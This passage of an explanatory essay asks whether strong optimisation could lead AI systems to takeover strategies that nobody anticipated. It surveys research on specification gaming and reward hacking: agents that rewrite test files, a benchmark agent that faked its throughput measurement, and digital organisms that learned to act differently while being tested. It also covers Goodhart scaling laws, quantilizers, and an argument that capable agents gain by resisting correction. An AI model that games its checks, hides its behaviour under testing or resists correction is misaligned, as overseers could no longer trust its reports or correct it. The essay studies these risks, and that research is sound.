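# Would strong optimisation lead AI systems to takeover strategies that people did not anticipate?

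## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Developers build modern AI systems by optimisation. They choose a score, and a training process adjusts the system over many attempts so that it scores better. These systems sometimes reach high scores in ways nobody planned, from admired moves in the board game Go to cheating. The question is whether the same process could lead an AI system to a strategy for taking control from people, and whether people would anticipate that strategy.

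*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) traces fears of machines taking control back at least to Alan Turing in 1951, and their recent form to writers of the 2000s and 2010s such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell. It treats "takeover avoidance" as one of several things researchers mean by alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Most of the evidence comes from much less serious cases, such as programs that cheat on coding tests, and the terms are easiest to learn from one of these.

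### A coding agent and its tests

An AI agent is a model that can write text and also act, for instance by editing files and running programs. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small task for such agents. The agent receives some numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that reaches the target using each number exactly once. For example, if the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the target is 39, one answer is (5 + 8) × 3. The agent can edit both solution.py, which contains the puzzle and a blank for the answer, and test.py, which contains the program that checks the answer.

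The agent's policy is the rule that determines how likely it is to take each action in each situation. In practice the policy is the trained model, a very large set of numbers called weights that turn what the agent has seen so far into probabilities for its next action, so the same agent can behave differently on two tries at the same puzzle. One complete try, from reading the files to the last edit, is a rollout. Each rollout earns a reward of 1 if test.py reports success and 0 if it does not (the real training adds a small reward for correct formatting). Reinforcement learning trains the agent by trial and error, changing the weights so that the actions in well-rewarded rollouts become more likely.

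The developer wants a correct expression. The test result is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for that goal. An agent can earn the reward by writing (5 + 8) × 3, which equals the target of 39. It can also change the target to 16 and write 3 + 5 + 8, or rewrite test.py so that it always reports success. Khalifa and colleagues count a rollout as reward hacking when the tests pass but the original puzzle remains unsolved. They can identify these cases exactly because arithmetic is easy to check separately, and they keep that separate check out of the training.

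Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, writes J(π) for the average true reward of a policy π and Ĵ(π) for its average proxy reward. Suppose that 70 of 100 rollouts pass the tests and 40 contain a correct expression. Then Ĵ is 0.7 and J is 0.4, and if every correct expression passes, the other 30 passing rollouts are hacks. Training pushes Ĵ up, which may or may not raise J. Errors in a proxy do harm by favouring some behaviour over other behaviour. A grader that added the same bonus to every score would do no harm, as Wahi points out, because it would leave the ranking of the options unchanged.

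The true reward is harder to measure outside toy puzzles. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents long tasks with visible tests, then runs hidden tests that combine features that the visible tests check one at a time. Every model could get full marks on the visible tests for every task, and the benchmark measures hacking by how far scores drop on the hidden tests. Ordinary bugs also cause a drop, so this measure is less precise than the one in *Countdown-Code*.

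Specification gaming is the broader term for such behaviour. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as satisfying the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. Any kind of optimiser can do it. Reward hacking is specification gaming by a system that is trained or graded using a reward, and it includes tampering with the grader.

### Pressure in training and pressure in deployment

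Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process favours high-scoring options. Picking the best of a thousand candidates applies more of it than picking the better of two, and a long training run applies more than a short one. Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* describes Yudkowsky's proposal to measure it by how small a target the process hits in the whole space of possibilities.

In training, optimisation pressure changes the weights, so a trick that earned reward on one batch of puzzles becomes more likely on the next. In deployment, when the agent works for users, the weights normally stay fixed and the pressure takes other forms. The agent can draft several solutions and submit the one that scores best, or run the tests, read the error and try again. It can also keep notes from one job to the next, which other copies of it can also read. Wahi sorts these into selection among outputs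 and changes to persistent text, and warns that the whole system can adapt without any update to its weights. In one production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised the rate at which an AI judge approved the system's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at finding defects did not improve.

*COBALT* (2026) uses the established term "in-context reward hacking" for this kind of gaming, which arises at test time as a model repeatedly revises its work against flawed feedback. *InferenceBench* (2026) scores agents on how much faster they can make a language model run. One agent, running GPT-5.3 Codex, gamed this score by handing in a server that reported 118 million tokens (fragments of words) per second. Judging by the logs, the agent had subverted the measurement and left the model no faster. It also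 narrowly passed the accuracy check, with 122 correct answers against a threshold of 121.6. A single run can't show how much of the trick came from search during the task and how much from habits learned in earlier training.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, come somewhat closer to separating a steady propensity to hack from something learned during a run. They had models play ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and the answer in a hidden file. Two of the five models never opened the file. The other three often played several games before hacking the game by opening it, and then almost always opened it again in later games. Some of that repetition would appear even if memory had no effect, because games that follow a hack come mostly from the runs most prone to hacking. But a run with a steady, high propensity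 would have hacked in its first game, so a late start followed by near-certain repetition suggests that the models learned something during the run.

The effects of the two kinds of pressure are stored in different places, one in saved notes and the other in the model's weights. People can read and delete a saved note, though Wahi cautions that a short instruction may have effects that are hard to predict from its text. A change to the weights is much harder to interpret, and it is present wherever the model is used. A developer can combine training and deployment by training on records of deployed work or by letting the weights change during deployment, although *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) assumes separate phases for simplicity.

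### What counts as a takeover

A takeover occurs when one or more AI systems gain control over the world that people cannot reverse, partly because the systems chose a plan to gain it. An agent that copies itself to an outside server has not taken over if engineers delete the copy the next day. It is also not a takeover if people hand more and more decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back, but no AI planned for this. That outcome might be just as bad for people, but it doesn't require any AI to find a strategy.

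In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) use the broader notion of loss of control, which begins when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Following the International AI Safety Report, they call loss of control passive when it happens gradually and active when AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight. A takeover is an extreme form of active loss of control and need not be violent.

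### What "not anticipated" can mean

A strategy can catch people out by its kind, its route or its timing.

A kind of strategy is unforeseen if nobody had thought of it at all. Designers can miss a kind of strategy because, as Krakovna and colleagues explain, their false assumptions are usually "details that simply never occurred to the designer". They imagine a system for directing traffic whose designer took for granted that the routing software has no security holes. A security engineer would think of such holes at once, so it matters who failed to foresee the strategy. It is common to find that the designer missed a strategy, but much harder to establish that the whole field did.

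If only the route is unforeseen, people expected this sort of strategy but not the particular way of carrying it out. Anyone who lets an agent edit test.py can foresee tampering, but may still overlook the one line that makes it easy. Move 37, the most famous surprise in AI, is arguably another example. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how DeepMind's program AlphaGo played it against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalls that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move was a shoulder hit, which Go players learn early. Players conventionally used it on the third or fourth line of the board, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth.

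Being wrong only about timing is the mildest form of surprise, though not necessarily the safest. People may have published descriptions of both the strategy and the route, but if these arrive years earlier than expected, the planned defence may not have been built yet.

The differences affect which protections work. Cutting an agent off from the internet blocks many routes of a known kind, including some that no one has listed, but it does not stop an agent that works by persuading its own users.

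### The steps between a possible strategy and a takeover

A strategy for takeover would have to get through five steps.

1. The AI produces it, either as an action that it happens to sample in training or as an idea that comes up in planning. An AI can't choose a takeover plan if its planning never includes one.
2. It scores well by some measure. In training this is the reward, and in planning it is the AI's own estimate of what the plan would achieve.
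3. Something reinforces or selects it, so that it becomes more than a one-off.
4. The AI prefers it to the harmless options, given what it stands to gain or lose.
5. It works before people stop it.

The third step is less straightforward for takeover than for cheating on tests. Training can reinforce an edit to test.py because the edit can occur thousands of times and does no harm when it fails. Demski distinguishes selection, where a process can try many options and get feedback on each, from control, where a system follows a single path, as a guided missile does. Ordinary training is selection, but a real takeover attempt would be control, with no chance to run it a thousand times and keep the best result.

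Reinforcement would therefore have to act on something more general than the plan. One candidate is what Mallen and Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, call a cognitive pattern, meaning any computation inside an AI that influences its actions. They say that training selects a pattern when the pattern gains influence. Rewarding a coding agent for passing tests might strengthen a narrow habit of editing test files, but it might also strengthen a general tendency to seek reward by any available means, which could later lead the agent to plans it never tried in training. A capable planner might find such plans even without this reinforcement, because it can compare imagined plans while it works, though the quality of its search would depend on the accuracy of its model of the world.

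Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next, because a model in training may never use a loophole that would score well. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, study models that learn mathematics from an AI judge. Some judges accept absurd answers, such as a lone bracket. The paper cites earlier experiments in which one judge accepted many such answers but the model training against it never exploited this, while a model training against a more accurate judge did exploit that judge's mistakes.

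Uuk and colleagues similarly separate their evidence, rating 19 studies on eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. They judged reward hacking and strategic deception "weakly plausible", autonomous replication "speculative", and situational awareness (roughly, a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running) "weakly implausible". Their overall rating of "weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The ratings cover models up to mid-2025, so they provide little information about current ones. The researchers did not model how the properties would combine.

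The chance that a given strategy gets through all five steps is the product of its chances at each step, given that it passed the earlier ones. If each chance is even, the product is 1 in 32, or about 3%. The chance that some strategy succeeds may be higher than this. An AI able to devise a workable plan is probably also better at carrying one out, so its chances at the later steps may be high once it has passed the earlier ones. There may also be a great many strategies and attempts.

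### Two starting positions

On one view, an optimiser will find whatever strategies work, whether or not people intended them. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss, so the problem gets worse as algorithms improve. Ngo and colleagues add that an AI which strongly optimises for a goal will exploit even small loopholes in its constraints. If control over the world would help with many goals, then strong enough optimisation should eventually find ways to get it, including ways nobody has anticipated.

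The opposing view is that search finds only strategies that are near its starting point and earn reward along the way. Lyu and colleagues argue that training can strengthen a pattern only if the policy samples it and the judge rewards it. Of 174,760 answers from their untrained starting model, 19 showed any of the 14 families of cheating they were looking for, and without deliberate seeding no cheating took hold within 300 training steps. Khalifa and colleagues found that only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to hack under reinforcement learning alone. The models were small and the training runs were short, which limits how far these results generalise.

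Both sides can agree on how the mechanism works. A language model typically gives every possible sequence of words some probability above zero, as Wahi notes, so it could in principle already output a takeover plan. The question is whether any practical amount of sampling or training would produce one. Silver describes the training of AlphaGo and its successor as millions of "micro discoveries", each building on the last and close to it, which led to openings that Go players had not found in thousands of years. Supporters of the second view therefore have to argue that no similar series of small, rewarded steps leads from ordinary work to takeover. Every game of Go ends in a clear win or loss, and the world has no equivalent signal, so supporters of the first view have to explain what would reward the steps in between.

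## Solutions that optimisers found and their designers did not expect

For decades, researchers shared stories of surprising solutions mostly by word of mouth. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected 32 of them from people who work with evolutionary algorithms, which copy candidate solutions with random changes and keep the better ones. *Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018) merged several lists into one that also covered other kinds of AI and held around 60 examples by 2020.

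The most recent collection is *AI Finds A Way*, which Dharna and colleagues published in August 2026. It contains 26 anecdotes, 16 of them new, from the work of over 100 researchers. It mostly leaves out safety tests staged to see whether a model will deceive or blackmail someone. In nearly all of its cases, people were surprised while trying to do something else.

### Six cases

AlphaGo, the program that played Move 37, was first trained to imitate people. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how a network was trained to predict expert players' moves, then trained further on games against itself, where only winning counted, and combined with a search through possible continuations. Silver has recalled that AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing Move 37 at one in 10,000, so a pure imitator would almost never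 have chosen it. AlphaGo chose it because its self-play training and search led it to rate the move highly as a way to win. In DeepMind's London office, the colleague narrating the match paused, taken aback, and the people watching, at least one of whom had helped to build the program, spent the next hour or two trying to work out the plan.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, hoping for clever limbs or snake-like movement. He scored each creature on its average ground speed during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and moved by falling over. A tall body starts with a lot of potential energy, which a fall turns into speed. Some creatures added a somersault to keep moving. Sims closed the loophole by letting each creature settle before the scoring began.

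Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump and found that a corrected score can still have a loophole. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on a long thin pole, which toppled head first and swung its foot into the air without jumping. Lehman and colleagues recount that this scored nearly ten times better than earlier jumps.

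The standard example from reinforcement learning is a boat race. Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI trained an agent to play the racing game CoastRunners and used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. The game also gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. On average, it scored about 20% higher than human players, so circling was the better policy under that reward. Dharna and colleagues point out that nobody could have predicted this from the reward alone, because it also depended on the lagoon and the placement of the targets.

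Sometimes the score measures the right thing, but the agent gets around the rules of its environment. Mikayel Samvelyan, Jakob Foerster and colleagues trained teams of agents to fight small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. Rewards rose, and the researchers thought training was working until they watched the battles. The agents were running out of the area in which the training software controlled them, which is much easier to learn than fighting as a team. Once they left that area, StarCraft's built-in computer player, which was fairly competent, took over the units and fought the battle.

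Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to play the dungeon game NetHack, and based part of its reward on a language model's judgement of what progress looks like. The agent's task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down, which earlier methods had often failed to do. It succeeded in 40% of attempts without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mould, which in NetHack causes hallucinations that make monsters change their appearance at random. Eventually a monster beside the agent looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted the task as complete. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick in the same environment. The researchers suspect that the language model's guidance led the agent to explore more deeply and so find rarer parts of the game.

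### Hide-and-seek over 380 million games

An OpenAI experiment shows how long a search can run before a new strategy appears. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, had two teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned 1 point at each step if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers' reward was the reverse. Nothing in the reward mentioned boxes or ramps. The strategies appeared in this order:

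| New strategy | Games played by then |
|---|---|
| Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place | about 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters | about 100 million |
| Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there | about 110 million |
| Seekers ride on top of boxes to reach the shelters | about 380 million |

The researchers had thought locking away the ramps would be the last step. But the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and "surf" it to the shelter. "We were not expecting that to happen," Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine. Surfing works because an agent's movement action pushes its body even when it is off the ground, so a seeker holding the box beneath it carries the box along. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

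For roughly 270 million games, a list of strategies ending with the locked ramps would have looked complete. According to *Emergent tool use*, OpenAI's post about the experiment, runs that used much less data for each update never reached even the locked ramps in the games allotted to them. So if a strategy doesn't appear in a small run, that is only weak evidence that it won't appear in a larger one. However, Baker and colleagues think that this small world probably holds no strategies beyond the ones they saw.

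The experiment also suggests what could reward the stages between ordinary behaviour and a complicated strategy. Each team's defence gave the other team a new problem, and box surfing built on the seekers' earlier use of ramps, without anyone designing a series of lessons that led to it. Competition between AI systems and the people or programs guarding them could create stages in a similar way. In hide-and-seek, though, every stage was rewarded within a single game of 240 time steps, and a seeker that failed could try again in the next game.

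### Why the same search yields discoveries and exploits

An optimiser chooses between solutions by their scores, which don't separately record what the designer meant. In one experiment, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the red block upside down. Krakovna and colleagues place this trick at one end of a spectrum of unexpected solutions and AlphaGo's Move 37 at the other. They say there is no objective way to tell the two types of solution apart. People call Move 37 a discovery and the block trick an exploit because they like only the first result.

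A single project can produce both useful discoveries and exploits. Google DeepMind's FunSearch has a language model write and revise short programs, which an automatic evaluator scores. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The researchers noticed a symmetry in its programs and used it to narrow the search, which led to the largest improvement in one of the problem's bounds in 20 years. Alex Novikov, who worked on the project, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch also produced programs that gamed the evaluator. Some returned complex numbers where the evaluator expected ordinary ones. In one case, FunSearch found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to one that was easier to match.

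Sometimes a solution is both new and unwanted. A team using reinforcement learning to control the plasma in a real fusion reactor kept it stable for two seconds, which the reactor's physicists had thought impossible. The controller did this with magnetic coils built for another purpose. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new, but asked the team never to use it again because the strain might break the machine. Nobody had written into the reward that the controller should avoid those coils, as an engineer would have known to do.

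Different algorithms often arrive at similar exploits. One team used an evolutionary algorithm to find the fastest gait for a six-legged robot at every possible level of foot contact. They assumed it could not walk without its feet touching the ground, but the algorithm found a gait in which the robot flipped over and walked on its elbows. Batra and colleagues later ran a reinforcement learning method on a simulated humanoid, after removing the rule that ended an attempt when it fell. The humanoid dropped to the ground and pushed itself along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the floor. The loophole comes from the task's score and environment together, so any search that covers enough possibilities may find it.

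Unexpected solutions may also outnumber the intended ones. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, expecting the textbook solution, in which the robot steers gently from side to side. Many robots spun their way to the light instead. Lehman and colleagues explain that spinning took up an extremely large part of the space that evolution was searching, and the textbook solution only a tiny part, because it needed a delicate balance. Spinning was also more robust.

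Whether a system exploits a loophole can depend on where its training starts. OpenAI researchers trained a model on videos of people playing Minecraft, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for obtaining items. A glitch made an item appear in the inventory without the model having crafted it, and this still earned the reward. The model that had learned from a broad range of videos exploited the glitch and never got as far as making a pickaxe. Under the same reward, a version that had learned only from the first few minutes of human games did not exploit the glitch, perhaps because it had a stronger habit of crafting items properly. This supports the view that a search tends to find solutions near its starting point.

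### What the anecdotes can prove

These collections cannot show how often such surprises happen, because they leave out the training runs that went as planned. Dharna and colleagues asked for stories of AI surprising its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 from 90 submissions as a set of "greatest hits". Many surprises also go unreported, because researchers usually fix the bug, rerun the experiment and leave the episode out of the paper. Lehman and colleagues believe that surprises are common, but they suggest a survey of researchers to measure this.

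Many of these solutions surprised only one team, and a specialist might have predicted them. The Atari game Q*bert provides a stronger example. An evolutionary algorithm playing it exploited two bugs, one of which people already knew about. The other made the platforms blink while the score rose rapidly, and it raised the best score by an AI from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about this bug, even though people had played the game for decades.

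A more serious objection is that most of the exploits were short, local and quickly rewarded. The boat scored on every lap, and Sims's creatures had ten seconds. A takeover would take far longer and might bring no reward along the way. However, training can produce long plans when a game has a definite result and a computer can play it repeatedly. Diplodocus, Meta's program for a version of the board game Diplomacy without conversation, carried out plans that lasted many turns. The expert player Markus Zijlstra remembers a game in which it used its moves to signal friendship until he left himself a little open, and then "immediately launched a crippling attack". An AI system could not practise a real-world takeover in this way, so training could shape such a plan only if developers built a good enough simulation or the relevant skills carried over from other tasks.

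The case that most resembles escaping human control involved no planning. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, timed the mutant in an isolated test, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared. Ofria switched to random inputs like those in the normal environment. The organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so they had a chance of passing the test and copying faster afterwards. Ofria finally stopped them by tracking copying rates along each family line. The test had deleted organisms that copied faster while being tested,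 which favoured those that copied faster only outside it. However, the organisms never affected anything outside the simulation, and Ofria could change its rules as often as necessary.

The anecdotes do show that designers can't always list in advance everything a search will find. One sound counterexample is enough to establish this, even if people gathered the anecdotes selectively. Krcah and Ofria had good reason to be confident, because each had studied one exploit and built a defence against it before the next one appeared. A safety case therefore can't rest on the fact that nobody has thought of a way for an AI system to take control. But it doesn't follow that a search would find a way, and none of these cases comes close to a takeover.

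Lehman and colleagues report that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do, although new simulations still surprise them. These researchers learned by watching exploits happen, fixing them and starting again, which nobody could do after an irreversible takeover.

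## How stronger selection raises the odds of a rare action

The anecdotes don't show how quickly the odds of a surprise grow as a search gets stronger. A short calculation gives the answer for the simplest kind of optimisation, in which a policy that does not change between rounds produces options and a scorer ranks them. The base distribution is the probability of the policy producing each option before any selection.

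### Drawing more samples

Suppose an action has probability p in the base distribution. A single draw misses it with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one draw contains it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This is at most np, because the chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances.

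If p is one in a million, a thousand draws have about a 0.1% chance of including the action, and a million draws have about a 63% chance. A developer who tests the policy a thousand times will almost certainly not see the action, but users who run it a million times probably will.

Best-of-n sampling goes one step further and returns the draw with the highest score. This stronger selection favours a rare action only if that action outscores nearly all the common ones. If the rare action outscores everything else, best-of-n returns it whenever it appears, so with a million draws the chance is again 63%. But if 1% of ordinary options score higher, best-of-n returns the rare action only when none of them is in the sample. The chance of that peaks at about 1 in 27,000 when n is 100. By n = 1,000 it has dropped to about 1 in 23 million, far below the one-in-a-million chance of getting the action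 in a single draw.

Wahi works through a case with five possible outputs. The best of them has a true reward of 0.9, and the policy produces it 16% of the time. A flawed scorer gives its top score to an output with a true reward of only 0.1, which the policy produces once in 200 tries. Wahi's figures give these averages for best-of-n:

| Draws (n) | Chance of returning the overrated output | Average proxy score | Average true reward |
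|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 4% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 39% | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

True reward rises up to eight draws and then loses that gain, while the proxy score rises throughout. Wahi also tests a scorer that overrates the most common output, whose true value is zero. With that scorer, true reward falls from the second draw onwards, so overrating a common output does harm even under very weak selection.

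### Quantilizers

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed limiting this effect with a quantilizer, which ranks the options by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a base distribution that weights actions by how likely a person is to take them. The quantilizer is then a compromise between imitating people and maximising the score.

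In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Carey (2019) sets out the main property, which takes three steps to prove. D(a) denotes the base probability of an action a.

1. Starting from the highest score, keep options until their base probabilities add up to q. If the last one overshoots, keep only part of its probability.
2. Divide every kept probability by q, so that together they add up to 1.
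3. An option kept whole now has probability D(a)/q, one kept in part has less, and a discarded one has zero. No action has become more than 1/q times likelier.

Suppose each action has a hidden cost c(a) that is never negative. The quantilizer's expected cost is the sum of each action's probability times its cost. Each probability is at most D(a)/q, so the expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of its base distribution, and it raises the probability of a one-in-a-million action to at most one in 100,000. Best-of-n has the same kind of limit, with n in place of 1/q, because it can only return an action that appears among its n samples.

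An unlimited maximiser takes the top-scoring option however rare it is. It can make a one-in-a-million or one-in-a-trillion action certain, so no fixed factor limits how much it can raise an action's odds. *Another view of quantilizers* explains that this is dangerous even when scores are accurate on average over the base distribution, because they can still be badly wrong about a rare action. Overrating a one-in-a-million action by a million points adds only one point to the average error, but a maximiser chooses that action. Taylor proved that if people know only the base distribution's expected cost, no other strategy with the same limit on cost can guarantee a better result than a quantilizer.

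The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the problem of where to get one we can trust. The guarantee can also fail when harms and benefits cancel out. If one action does 1,000 units of harm and an equally likely one prevents 1,000, the base distribution's expected harm is zero, yet a quantilizer that takes the top half may always choose the harmful action. Carey shows that the guarantee disappears when hidden benefits have no upper limit.

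Repeated selection can also make a rare plan likely. If a plan has ten steps, each with a 10% chance under the base distribution, the whole plan would occur by chance once in 10 billion attempts. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses each step separately could carry it out with certainty if each step scored highest when its turn came. Ranking whole plans instead of single steps restores the limit, but the system then has to evaluate whole plans in advance.

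Carey tested the method on three simple games with flawed scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the real aim was to travel and stay upright. The quantilizers beat an ordinary reinforcement learner in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with q at 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only game to which the guarantee applied.

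### Goodhart's law and the curve of true reward

Researchers usually discuss these failures as cases of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms of it in 2018, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies them to language models.

In the regressional form, the proxy is the true reward plus random noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for lucky noise. If the true reward and the noise both follow bell curves with equal spread, the true reward rises half as much as the proxy. In the extremal form, the highest scores lie in a region where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. For instance, longer answers may be better across all the examples a scorer has learned from, but extremely long ones are not. In the causal form, the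 proxy and the goal share a cause, so raising one does not raise the other. In the adversarial form, the AI manipulates the proxy on purpose.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the combined effect. Human judgements are expensive, so a large "gold" reward model, a network that scores answers, stood in for people. It labelled pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models learned from the labels. The researchers then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score. They measured optimisation by KL divergence, which is zero when the policy's probabilities match those it started with and grows as they move apart. Best-of-n with a thousand draws has a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats, the natural-logarithm unit, and 60,000 draws bring it only to about 10. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

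- for best-of-n, R = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α reflects how fast true reward rises at first, and β how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Under best-of-n, true reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. They attribute the fall in true reward mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, because simple regressional noise would slow the rise but could not reverse it.

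Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the true score fell. Surprisingly, a larger policy exploited the proxy no faster than a smaller one, though the experiment compared only two sizes. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model.

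### When the errors have heavy tails

How badly selection goes wrong depends on how often the scorer makes very large errors. Suppose each option's quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its score is that quality plus an independent error. If the errors follow the same bell curve, more selection helps, raising the average quality of the top-scoring option from about 1.8 with 100 options to about 3.4 with a million.

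Now suppose the error exceeds any value x above 1 with probability 1/x², so that one option in a hundred has an error above 10 and one in a million above 1,000. The top-scoring option out of 100 then has an average quality of only about 0.3, and the top one out of a million less than 0.01. Among a million options, the largest error is typically around 1,000 while quality hardly ever exceeds 5, so the option with the largest error almost always wins, and its quality is on average no better than that of an option picked at random.

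An error of this kind is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Developers often penalise KL divergence in the hope of keeping a model close to its trusted starting point. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to that starting point and being no more useful than before. These policies behave normally almost all the time and very rarely take an action with an extremely high score. In the example above, a policy that picks options with errors over 1,000 on 1% of occasions raises the average score by about 20 points with a KL divergence of less than 0.1 nats.

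Kwa and colleagues show that usefulness can instead grow without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Independence is a strong condition. In their counterexample, errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but they occur only among mediocre options, so strong selection picks mediocre options.

The researchers tested two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They searched for unusual inputs with high scores and found some, but these were so improbable that producing one even 1% of the time would take about 13 nats and gain only 0.03 points. They could not search all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. They also say training would more likely move far from its starting point than settle on the strange policies in their proof.

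Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" in their title to mean that optimisation fails to raise true reward. True reward falls below its starting level only if the options with large errors are also worse than average. The researchers suspect that this is the case for real reward models.

### What recent work has added

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If K is the allowed KL divergence and M the number of comparisons that trained the scorer, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

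√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the KL divergence and log M, where M is the number of comparisons, limits the gain. Allowing a KL divergence much beyond log M brings no further gain and risks exploiting the scorer's errors. If data are the limit, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons. The proof assumes that true rewards follow a bell curve. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Aouad and colleagues also point to a related model by Marklund and others, in which an agent that optimises only for outcomes, over a large space of possible outcomes, performs catastrophically with high probability.

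Wahi compares three ways to optimise: changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and rewriting its prompt. The comparison shows that KL divergence by itself is a poor guide to danger. If the scorer's errors span a range of width w, a policy at KL divergence d can add at most w√(d/2) to the average error, but it may add less. In one of Wahi's examples, a policy at 0.28 nats moves away from the scorer's mistake, while another at only 0.013 nats moves towards it, so the scorer overstates the second policy's reward by more. Wahi concludes that none of the three methods is always the safest.

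The effects of these methods also compound. Best-of-n can return only actions that the policy already samples, but a new prompt can change which actions those are. If a prompt raises an action's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, the chance that the action appears at least once in a thousand samples rises from 0.1% to 63%. Training can also raise the action's probability by reinforcing it whenever it earns reward.

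### From strong optimisation to loss of control

In October 2025 a group of researchers used results like these to argue that continued optimisation of general-purpose agents is liable to end in irreversible loss of control. The argument of Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, runs as follows:

1. Training never satisfies its objective exactly, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and training stops before it reaches the optimum.
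2. The objective is itself only a proxy for what developers want.
3. Under strong optimisation, such gaps can make further optimisation useless or harmful.
4. Nobody can tell in advance where this begins, because nobody can write down the true goal, and the harmful case is a plausible default.
5. Capable agents score better if they keep running, gather resources and resist correction, so the harm takes the form of lost control.

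The first two steps are hard to dispute, but they show only that some gap exists, and a gap does no harm if it leaves the ranking of options unchanged.

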